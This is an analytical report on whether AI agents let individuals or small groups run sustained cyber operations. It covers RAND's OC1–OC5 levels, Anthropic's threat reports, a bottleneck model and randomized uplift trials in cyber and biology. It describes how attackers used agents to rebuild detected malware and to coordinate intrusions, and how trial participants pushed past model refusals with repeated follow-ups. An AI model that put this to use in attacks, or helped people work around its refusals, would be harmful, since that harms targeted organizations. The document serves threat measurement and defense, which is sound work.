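# Measuring how AI changes who can run sustained operations

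## Sustained operations, the actors who run them, and the claim that AI has changed the field

A sustained operation is a hostile effort in several stages that lasts for weeks or spans many targets, recovers when something goes wrong, and adapts to the people trying to stop it. Examples include a hacking campaign that spends months inside a government's networks and a propaganda effort that keeps publishing after platforms have removed its accounts. States, organized criminals and other groups with skilled staff have run most of these operations. AI systems can now do much technical work on their own, which has led to a dispute over whether a small group or one person could run a sustained operation without such staff. Researchers have tried to settle the dispute with several methods, which give different answers. Most of the evidence concerns cyber operations, with less on biology and propaganda.

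### What makes an operation sustained

Length is the easiest mark of a sustained operation to see, but breadth can stand in for it, because an actor who breaks into forty companies in two days may face as much coordination as one who spends two months in a single network. Recovery means that whoever is in charge finds another way to continue after a failure, such as a password that stops working or a tool that crashes. Adaptation means that the operation continues even as defenders search for the intruder and make changes. The two overlap, but many setbacks come from bugs and bad luck before defenders have noticed anything.

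The nearest official definition is that of *advanced persistent threat* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers an adversary that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to defenders' efforts to resist, and maintains the level of interaction its objectives need. These criteria are close to the marks above, but the definition also requires the adversary to have "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". Including both persistence and expertise was sensible as long as the two nearly always appeared together, but that assumption is now in dispute.

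An attack doesn't have to be sustained to do great harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes both one-off and sustained attacks. In one case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion collective ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours, so defenders had little time to respond and the attacker had few setbacks to recover from. In another, an espionage actor that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

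The boundary between a one-off attack and a campaign depends on what one counts. The quick theft was one of many by the same loose collective, and an attacker elsewhere in that collective spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with an AI service key stolen from one victim. Taken together, these break-ins look much more like a campaign than any of them does alone.

The marks also apply to other fields, though less neatly. In biology, a person who can write a good plan may still not know what to do when the first experiment fails. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), recommends that future evaluations measure recovery from failure separately from gathering information, planning, troubleshooting and physical laboratory work.

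### The stages of an intrusion

Security professionals call the ordered stages of an intrusion, from finding a target to reaching the goal, the attack chain or kill chain. The US nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of what attackers do during these stages. MITRE groups the techniques by purpose and calls each purpose a "tactic". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version dates from October 13, 2026 and has 15 tactics for attacks on company and government networks.

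In plain terms they run as follows. Attackers first gather information about possible targets and assemble the resources they will need. They get into the network and run their own code there. Once inside they try to keep their foothold, gain higher permissions and steal account names and passwords, all while hiding what they do and interfering with the tools that might reveal it. They learn how the network is laid out, move through it from one machine to the next, and stay in contact with the machines they control. At the end they collect the data they came for and send it out, or else they manipulate, interrupt or destroy the victim's systems. (Studies from before this year's revisions often refer to 14 tactics, because MITRE used to treat hiding and the disabling of defenses as one.)

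Real attackers skip stages and go back to earlier ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI companies could protect their research secrets, stresses that an individual technique is not a complete operation, and that a real campaign will usually chain several techniques, in sequence or in parallel. This matters for measurement because an AI system that performs one stage very well has not run an operation. Someone or something still has to carry the result into the next stage and decide what to do if it is useless.

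### Chatbots, agents and scaffolding

A language model on its own produces text. In a chatbot, the text goes to a person, who has to understand it, judge whether it is right and then do the work. An agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Scaffolding is the software that gives the model tools and memory and links its steps together. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a commercial agent that anyone with an account can install.

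Scaffolding can make a large difference even when the model is unchanged. Chan and colleagues observe that it can make a system more capable than the bare model, and give the example of CRISPR-GPT, in which several agents built on a language model help plan gene-editing experiments. Junior researchers used it to carry out successful edits.

AI agents can make up for weaknesses in unskilled attackers that chatbots cannot. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the "script kiddie", a hacker with so little skill that they could exploit even a known flaw only if a better programmer had prepared the code. A chatbot could offer such a person code and instructions, but they still had to get the code working. An agent can write the code on demand and run it, so the person only has to set the task and monitor it. A claim that AI does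 or does not help novices is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether they had a chatbot to advise them or an agent to do the work.

### Who runs operations: the levels OC1 to OC5

Attackers differ enormously in their means, and defenders need a way to describe those differences. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report for the US research organization RAND on protecting AI models from theft, proposed sorting operations into five operational capacity levels. It defined each level by comparison with a team of a given size and skill, working with a given amount of time and budget.

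| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Example actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | An individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | A world-renowned criminal hacking group |
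| OC4 | 100 people with experience in a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation |

The levels rate operations, so one actor can run operations at several levels. A capable hacking group on a low-priority job counts as OC2. The leading cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, by RAND's estimate, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Because the definitions say "comparable to", one person's operation would belong at OC3 if their AI agents really did match ten experienced professionals with months to spend and serious infrastructure.

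Nearly everything in the table increases from one level to the next, partly because of how the scale is designed. Nevo and colleagues note that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the target, but they chose to simplify these into one dimension. They present the levels as thresholds along a continuum, with each level including the capacities of those before it. OC3 is a visible exception because it includes the disgruntled employee, who has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already has inside access.

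The rest of the pattern reflects how the work used to get done. A long operation takes many hours of work, and until recently people had to do most of it. The labor in the table runs from a few person-days at OC1 to a hundred person-years at OC4. Different parts of an operation also need different skills (the OC4 definition mentions cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations), and few people are good at more than one or two. An actor who wanted to keep going for longer or hit more targets therefore had to recruit, and recruits added skill as well as hours. The only exception is the step from OC1 to OC2, where the actor is still one person but has more skill and more time.

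Agents could loosen that link. They add working hours, and perhaps skill, without adding people to the team, and they may add more of one than the other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds the RAND levels into its models of attack risk and separates several ways AI may help an attacker: filling gaps in knowledge and skill, letting the attacker scale up, and opening new types of target. A professional who uses agents to attack fifty companies instead of five has gained scale, while an amateur who uses them to attack one company that was previously too hard has gained skill. These gains are hard to distinguish on a single ladder, because both people have moved up it.

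### The claim, in two versions

The sharpest version of the claim that AI has changed who can run sustained operations comes from Anthropic, which has published it twice in different words. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published on June 3, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) drew on accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. They concluded that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning choosing an operation's goals, dividing up the work, linking the steps and correcting course. Their leading example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators had Claude Code carry out much of the intrusion, where others would have asked it for advice.

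The June text is slightly inconsistent about whether scaffolding already distinguishes one actor from another. In the key findings, scaffolding "will become" the differentiator once AI-enabled techniques are too common to tell actors apart. A few paragraphs later, the text describes the dividing line as having already moved. The claim can be read cautiously as a forecast supported by one striking case, or more boldly as a description of attackers today.

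The second version, from September 2026, makes a broader claim: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Anthropic says this is because AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It cites a politically motivated hacker, a few criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom sustained a multi-victim campaign that would have needed many skilled operators and specialist knowledge a year earlier. It adds that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication. Anthropic also says that the cases in the report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

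The June and September claims are different, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The June claim is about what makes some people who already misuse AI more dangerous than others, while the September claim is about what someone needs before they can begin. If the people who orchestrate agents well turn out to be mostly seasoned hackers, the June claim could be true and the September claim false.

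The September report notes that anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of the scaffolding from the 2025 espionage campaign. If so, scaffolding will not distinguish the dangerous actors for long, and the scarce part of orchestration would be the work people still did in Anthropic's cases, such as setting the targets and reviewing what the agents had stolen. The report also does not clearly separate labor from skill. Its headline is about sophistication, but its explanation starts with labor and tooling.

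### The reason for doubt

Controlled trials have found little help for novices. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They measured uplift, the difference AI makes to what people achieve with the same effort. The uplift for completing whole attack chains was generally too small to distinguish from chance. In biology, Chan and colleagues similarly found no clear uplift for novices at the laboratory bench, although novices gained a lot on purely digital tasks. If people with AI mostly cannot finish a staged attack on an undefended system, they seem unlikely to sustain a real one for weeks against active defenders.

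One weakness of the objection is that the cyber trial gave its participants the chatbots of 2025. When Sperisen and colleagues later set an agent the same challenges, it solved them with little guidance. AISI, which commissioned the trial, states in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* that current models can execute increasingly complex attack chains autonomously. The trial is therefore much weaker evidence about agents. But this does not establish that AI has changed the field, because the agent's targets in those challenges were passive systems, so it never had to adapt to resistance.

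### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence on the claim comes in five kinds, each suited to a different question.

- Trials with people compare participants who have AI with participants who do not, and so measure whether access to AI changes what a person can achieve.
- Exercises with AI agents place a system in a simulated or live network with little human help, to find out whether it can, in the words of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks built for such tests, "autonomously conduct realistic cyber attacks".
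- Documented cases reconstruct single real operations, and can establish that something has happened at least once and how the humans and the AI divided the work.
- Platform and incident data cover many accounts or attacks together, and bear on how common AI-enabled operations are and whether their number or severity is rising.
- Estimates of labor replaced convert what an AI system did into the hours, staff or money that people would have needed for the same work, as with AISI's "time horizons", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as estimates of how long a cybersecurity task, measured against human experts, AI can complete by itself.

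## Expertise, labor and orchestration, and what it means for one of them to be the bottleneck

All five kinds of evidence can show that someone achieved more with AI than they would have without it. Identifying what the AI supplied is harder, because an operation uses several inputs at once and more of any one can lead to the same result. Expertise is the technical knowledge and skill needed to carry out the operation's steps. Labor is the human hours the operation takes, regardless of the workers' skill. Orchestration is the work of directing the operation, from choosing goals to correcting course.

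The bottleneck is the input whose increase would most raise what an actor can achieve. One way to find it is to compare how much the actor would gain from different kinds of help. If they would gain most from another worker just like the ones they have, they are short of labor. If they would gain most from a specialist's advice, they are short of expertise, and if they would gain most from a good project manager, they are short of orchestration. An input can be essential without being the bottleneck, since more of it may add nothing. Two actors who use the same AI system can have different bottlenecks.

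### Three hard cases

A hobbyist can download a ready-made agent framework, as at least one criminal in Anthropic's cases did. The framework divides the task among agents and passes results from one to the next, so the hobbyist no longer needs the skill to do that part of the orchestration. Tools had already reduced the need for expertise in a similar way long before AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of online cybercrime communities, describes novices who started out with other people's tools and little idea of how they worked.

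The hobbyist still has to choose a target and notice when something has gone wrong. Expertise and orchestration are hard to separate here, because it often takes technical knowledge to see that an agent's report is false. A hobbyist who can't correct course may therefore lack expertise, even though correcting course is part of orchestration.

When a state team of experts uses AI to save labor, the AI can also take over some of the orchestration. The team has the same expertise as before and needs less labor, so it can run more operations, but no new actor has entered the field. The Russian-linked espionage group in Anthropic's report is close to this case. Its operators presumably knew how to rebuild a detected tool before they had agents to do it. But the agents also started the rebuilding themselves, which is a form of course correction, and the humans stepped in mainly to refine the instructions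 that drove the workflows.

A group with many unskilled workers has plenty of labor and little expertise. Hughes and colleagues describe a small-scale version of something like this in the cybercrime industry, where low-paid employees with almost no technical skill run automated tools. The expertise is in the tools, and whoever runs the business does the orchestration. AI that saves hours would cut such a group's wage bill without giving it access to harder targets. AI that supplies expertise might give it that access, but the managers would then have to coordinate many people doing different, difficult tasks instead of repeating one easy task.

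### An illustrative model

A small model shows why these inputs are hard to tell apart. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an attack has five steps and fails if any step fails. Then:

successes per year = (hours available ÷ hours per attempt) × (product of the step success rates)

An actor who has 1,500 hours a year and needs 300 per attempt can make five attempts a year. If each step succeeds half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed, and the actor can expect 0.16 successes a year, or about one every six years. The table compares this actor with three others who have more skill, lower labor needs, or both.

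| Actor | Hours per attempt | Success rate of each step | Attempts per year | Successes per year | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.16 | 32 |
| More skill | 300 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.64 | 3 |
| Less labor per attempt | 30 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.56 | 32 |
| Both | 30 | 0.8 | 50 | 16.4 | 3 |

More skill and less labor per attempt each multiply the number of successes by about ten, so counting only successes can't show which change took place. The ratio of attempts to successes can, because more skill lowers it from 32 to 3, while less labor per attempt doesn't change it.

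Few people can observe that ratio, because victims and security companies mostly report attacks that made some progress, and many failures leave nothing recognizable as an attempt. The ratio can also mislead. Suppose the actor who needs only 30 hours per attempt uses some of the freed time to retry every failed step once, which raises each step's success rate to 75%. Even if every attempt takes twice as long as before, the actor makes 25 attempts a year and succeeds in 5.9 of them, or about one in four. An observer would infer a large increase in skill, when the actor had only gained time to retry. Retrying helps only if the failures were partly bad luck. It doesn't help an actor who doesn't know how to perform the step, and alert defenders may not allow a second try.

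Multiplying step rates is also an unreliable way to estimate real risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on when an AI model's abilities should trigger safeguards, gives two figures for the chance that an attacker completes a full attack chain. Multiplying its probabilities for each step gives 0.084, while the results of AI agents on a complete simulated network suggest 0.60. The paper treats both as estimates of the same quantity, but they differ about sevenfold. They may differ partly because they describe different situations, since the step probabilities come from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The illustrative model is likewise better for comparing kinds of change than for forecasting.

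In a sustained operation, an intruder must keep access after breaking in. If defenders have a 10% chance each week of finding and evicting the intruder, the chance of lasting 26 weeks is 0.9^26, or about 6.5%. Even the actor with 16.4 successful break-ins a year would hold on to only about one of them for six months. If the actor gets straight back in after half of all evictions, the effective weekly risk falls to 5% and the chance of lasting 26 weeks rises to 26%, a fourfold gain. An actor whose steps each succeed half the time would only double their break-ins by making one step certain to succeed. Recovery therefore matters as much as entry here, but a test that ends at the first successful break-in does not measure it.

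Orchestration has no separate term in the formula. It affects the hours, because someone has to plan and supervise, and the success rates, because a step can go well and still produce nothing the next step can use. Suppose 30 of the original 300 hours go to directing the work and 270 to carrying it out. Halving the directing time then allows only about 5% more attempts. But if agents take over the other 270 hours, halving the directing time doubles the number of attempts. Directing the work now limits how many attacks the actor can make, even though it is no harder than before.

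### The argument that orchestration is the bottleneck

The argument that orchestration is the bottleneck follows the same reasoning. Its premises are that AI supplies technical skill on demand, that coordination stays scarce when skill becomes plentiful, and that only some actors can coordinate well.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) argues that AI systems now provide, at almost no cost per use, expertise that security professionals took years to acquire, and that the human's job becomes supervision. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's effects on the security of critical infrastructure, is more guarded. It finds that AI reduces the expertise attackers need, but that they still need access to the target, validation of their results and operational judgment.

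Hughes and colleagues are more skeptical. They drew on a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled, while novices got more use out of ready-made scripts. The main analysis stops in January 2026, around when coding agents became popular in these communities. Later posts show many more people using them, but newcomers' complaints still suggested that getting anything useful from the agents took substantial expertise. AI has improved quickly since most of these posts were written, so the premise is probably closer to the truth now, but it is still weaker for someone who can't tell good output from bad.

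Economics gives some support to the idea that coordination stays scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, describes Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, in which the failure of any one step ruins the whole production process. When automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still perform become more valuable. Programmers had a similar experience with Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. According to *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), its most successful users divided their work into small tasks that it could complete. Dividing the work was the more demanding part, and Copilot couldn't help with it.

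But the O-ring model implies only that whatever work people still do will become more valuable. It doesn't imply that people will keep doing the coordination, and the Copilot example predates agents that could plan long tasks. The premise also requires AI to improve more slowly at coordination than at technical work.

People seem to differ in how well they direct AI. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people lead teams of AI agents and, separately, teams of humans. Every member held some of the clues to a puzzle, such as finding the fault in a machine, and the leader had to draw out the clues and decide on an answer. Differences between leaders explained more than half of the variation in the AI teams' results. Across both kinds of team, leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles,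 and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. People who led AI agents well also tended to lead humans well, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for measurement error.

If this carries over to cyber operations, the people who gain most from agents could be good managers with no background in hacking, which would greatly widen the pool of possible actors. That is far from certain, because the leaders in the experiment had only short conversations with agents that held clues. They didn't have to supervise weeks of technical work or notice when an agent wrongly reported success, and noticing that may take a good deal of expertise.

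Guru and colleagues studied accounts involved in actual misuse and found that an actor's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. This fits the idea that something besides skill separates the dangerous actors. But the score has no separate component for orchestration, so that something could also be motive, choice of target or noise in the scoring.

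### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that agents will learn to coordinate too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that delegation to AI removes the human bottleneck on launching attacks, and that attackers may soon only have to describe targets and objectives. Some of this has already happened. Anthropic describes an espionage group, with two undergraduates among its operators, that used a lead agent to divide work among many other agents. The system saved target lists and instructions between sessions so that the agents could pick up where they had stopped. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step intrusion, which required it to link the steps as well as perform them.

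The shift could be sudden. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, holds that the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the adjacent steps. Much of the benefit arrives only once AI is reliable enough to make long chains worthwhile. For an attacker, a long chain would also remove many of the points at which a person has to check one result and set up the next task. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that humans remained in the loop for cyberattacks. People also still chose the targets in Anthropic's later cases, and while almost anyone can name a target, it is much harder to know which one is both valuable and poorly defended.

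The bottleneck may also lie outside the technical operation. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines the theft of American consumers' bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers that need only a password, so a thief needs a "mule", someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. The paper cites an estimate of up to 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. Sellers were offering credentials for 5% or less of the account balance, which would leave at least 95% for whoever could get the money out. A thief who was short of mules would have gained little by stealing more passwords.

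The same reasoning from surpluses and prices would work for other inputs. If AI made break-ins easy but cashing out stayed hard, stolen access should pile up and become cheaper. But Florêncio and Herley themselves warn that advertised prices on criminal markets don't show that anyone paid them.

Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about today's cybercrime. They argue that coding never limited the growth of these businesses, and that administration, cashing out and customer management mattered more. In 2026 they saw forum users announce finished AI-assisted projects and then complain that they couldn't make money from them. Some of that administrative work is arguably orchestration. Finding money mules and customers is different, because it depends on other people's cooperation. None of this applies to spies, because they don't need to cash out.

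Secrecy is another possible bottleneck. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's report ran a large automated system for collecting stolen credentials but exposed their own server's address and several access tokens. The target's design can also limit an operation. In the expert estimates that Barrett and colleagues collected for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, dividing a network into isolated segments created a barrier that AI could not overcome at any level of capability. Motive may be a bottleneck too, since many people already have the skills to attack a company and never do. Giving those skills to more people who don't want to use them wouldn't change the threat.

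Each hypothesis predicts something different:

| Hypothesis | Observations that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Expertise is the bottleneck | Novices gain most from AI that supplies skill; they complete steps they could not do before; attempts per success fall |
| Labor is the bottleneck | Skilled but understaffed actors gain most; attempts rise while attempts per success stay about the same |
| Orchestration is the bottleneck | People with equal technical skill and the same agents get very different results; better planning or management narrows the gap |
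| Agents coordinate as well as people | Agents do as well with one brief instruction as with close direction; differences between users shrink as models improve |
| Target choice, secrecy, cashing out or motive is the bottleneck | Stolen access piles up unused; break-ins rise without a matching rise in profit or harm; actors with the means still don't attack |

Changes in who attacks can hide these patterns. If AI draws in thousands of beginners, the number of attempts per success across all attackers may rise even though AI has made each person more skilled. The predictions are therefore much easier to test with data on individual actors, or at least on groups of similar actors.

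### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to locate bottlenecks by cost. It distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the speed and scale of attacks. This is close to the distinction between expertise and labor. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it could sharply lower the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult.

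The team analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack to study, including phishing and malware. Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the days of work and the direct expenses for each of seven phases, and the team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

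Any phase that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost counted as a bottleneck. Weaponization, preparing the malware or other tools for the attack, accounted for 36% on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Reconnaissance accounted for 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Installing the tools on the victim's systems accounted for only 3%. Some averages depend heavily on a single attack. The final phase, in which attackers pursue their actual objective, cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it.

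The team then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, 50 unpublished security challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. It solved 11. Its success rate was highest in operational security (40%), which includes avoiding detection, and lowest in exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). It often made small syntax errors in long tasks or kept trying minor variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. Current models are far stronger, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

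The cost estimates hold expertise fixed by assuming the attacker is always a competent professional. They show where such a person would spend time, so they mainly measure labor. A novice might get stuck at a phase that takes an expert an hour. Orchestration has no estimate of its own, so any time spent on planning and handovers is either included somewhere in the seven phases or missing. All 13 cases were also high-impact attacks, which show little about where less successful attackers give up.

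The hours a phase takes can also be a poor guide to how much it limits an attacker. In the illustrative model, eliminating the work in a phase that takes 36% of the hours allows 56% more attempts, while doing the same for a phase that takes 3% allows only about 3% more. But if that shorter phase fails half the time, making it reliable would double the number of successes.

Later work has put more weight on success rates. Barrett and colleagues use estimates of how likely an attacker is to complete each step. Their experts took a 50% starting rate for running malicious code as a sign that this step isn't usually the main bottleneck for a capable criminal group (OC3). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats moving between machines and extracting data as bottlenecks. Both steps come much later in an attack than the phases DeepMind found most costly. The paper relies partly on tests in simulated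 networks where the agent already has initial access, which may explain some of this difference, because such tests can't detect a bottleneck in the preparation.

"Capability bottleneck analysis" was still only a suggested project in July 2026. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for research into which gaps in capability limit attackers and how AI might shift those limits. Three of them work at Irregular, which supplied DeepMind's challenges under its former name, Pattern Labs. They also propose a consistent dataset of past operations, covering the attackers' aims, constraints and capabilities as well as the results, because that information is now scattered across reports that are hard to compare. They want the analysis to treat states, criminals, terrorists and hacktivists separately, since the same new capability may matter a great deal to one group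 and very little to another.

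## Uplift: what randomized trials with people have found

Measuring one person's uplift directly would mean watching them attempt the same task both with AI and without it, but someone who has worked through a task once can't then attempt it fresh. Randomized trials get around this by comparing groups. Researchers assign each participant by chance to work with or without AI, and then calculate:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

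Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't, and either difference could explain why they do better. When a random draw decides who gets AI, only luck can make the groups differ in skill or determination, and statisticians can work out how large a difference luck is likely to produce. Documented attacks lack this comparison, so an investigator may be able to show that a hacker used AI at every stage, but not how far the hacker would have got without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in workplaces, where AI use and better performance can rise together without one causing the other.

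In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the result with AI by the result without it, instead of taking the difference. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both gains of four percentage points, but the first is a fivefold increase and the second is an increase of only 8%. The ratio becomes unstable when very few people succeed unaided, and infinite when nobody does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people an ability they didn't have before.

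### The RAND trial of cyberattack skills

Aguirre and colleagues ran a trial for AISI on attackers below expert level, which RAND published in May 2026. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants from several skill tiers attempted security challenges, half of them with AI and half without. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and they included three complete attack chains. The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all as chatbots. Participants had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

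Most of the estimated effects on completing a chain were statistically insignificant in every skill tier. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide very little evidence about uplift. A trial of this size would almost certainly have missed an increase in the chance of success from 1% to 3%. On the easiest chain, which was more informative, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds.

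Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were also not statistically significant. The speed figures cover only people who finished, and randomization doesn't make the finishers in each group comparable, as it does the full groups. If AI enabled some slow novices to finish who would otherwise have quit, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the real gain would be larger than 2.2 times.

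Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave beginners basic skills or the motivation to keep going more than it helped with every later step. This kind of help adds little to the chance of completing a long attack. In the five-step illustration used earlier, where each step succeeds half the time, raising only the first step to 80% lifts the chance of completing the chain from 3% to 5%, while raising all five to 80% lifts it to 33%. But extra motivation could draw in people who would not otherwise have started. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

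The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could get from commercial products with their safeguards on. It probably understates what they could have done with equally capable models that never refused.

### Why an insignificant effect may still be real

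Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A small trial can easily miss this threshold even when AI makes a big difference. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

Suppose that 20% of novices would complete the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it, which is a gain of 18 points. The 20% is an assumption for the sake of the example. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, at 80% power, is:

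n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is the success rate without AI (0.20), b is the rate with AI (0.38), and p is the average of the two (0.29). The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. The formula gives about 98 people per group, or 196 novices in all, which is more than the 157 participants across all skill tiers in RAND's trial. If half of those participants were novices, each group would have had about 39, and the power would have been only about 42%. The trial would then have been more likely than not to report an insignificant result even if AI nearly doubled the novices' success rate.

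The formula divides by the square of the gain, so detecting small gains requires very large trials. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, the size of gain RAND saw among technical participants, would take about 1,100 people per group.

The true effect was not necessarily large. With 39 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around an 18-point gain would run from roughly −2 to +38 points, which includes both no benefit and a near tripling of the success rate. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker, because it rests on comparing two uncertain gains. At these group sizes, chance alone would produce a gap of 13 points or more between the tiers' gains about a third of the time.

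### Biology at the bench and on the computer

Trials in biology have been larger and longer, and one of them had the same statistical problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Each person worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modeled a laboratory workflow of concern for biosecurity. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use the leading AI models of the time. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group.

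Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, the AI group had the higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

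The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are still hard to reconcile with a very large effect, at least for these participants and the models of mid-2025. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ends at 2.62, well below the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

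The gains were much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

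The design behind these numbers was weaker than Hong's. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, and most of them did a single long task. The other ten people alternated between working with and without AI on the written and multiple-choice questions that made up six of the eight task sets. Alternating controls for each person's general ability, but with ten people, a few unusual individuals can strongly affect the results. The randomized tasks gave mixed results. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. On a long research task, AI users did no better (0.53 against 0.58), perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the paper containing the key information.

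Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the difference between written and physical work. On a written task, the AI's output can be the finished answer, and the user only has to recognize it and hand it in. At the bench, the user has to carry out the advice by hand, use unfamiliar equipment and judge by eye whether the result looks right. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Beginners also struggled to recognize bad advice. The AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group did, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

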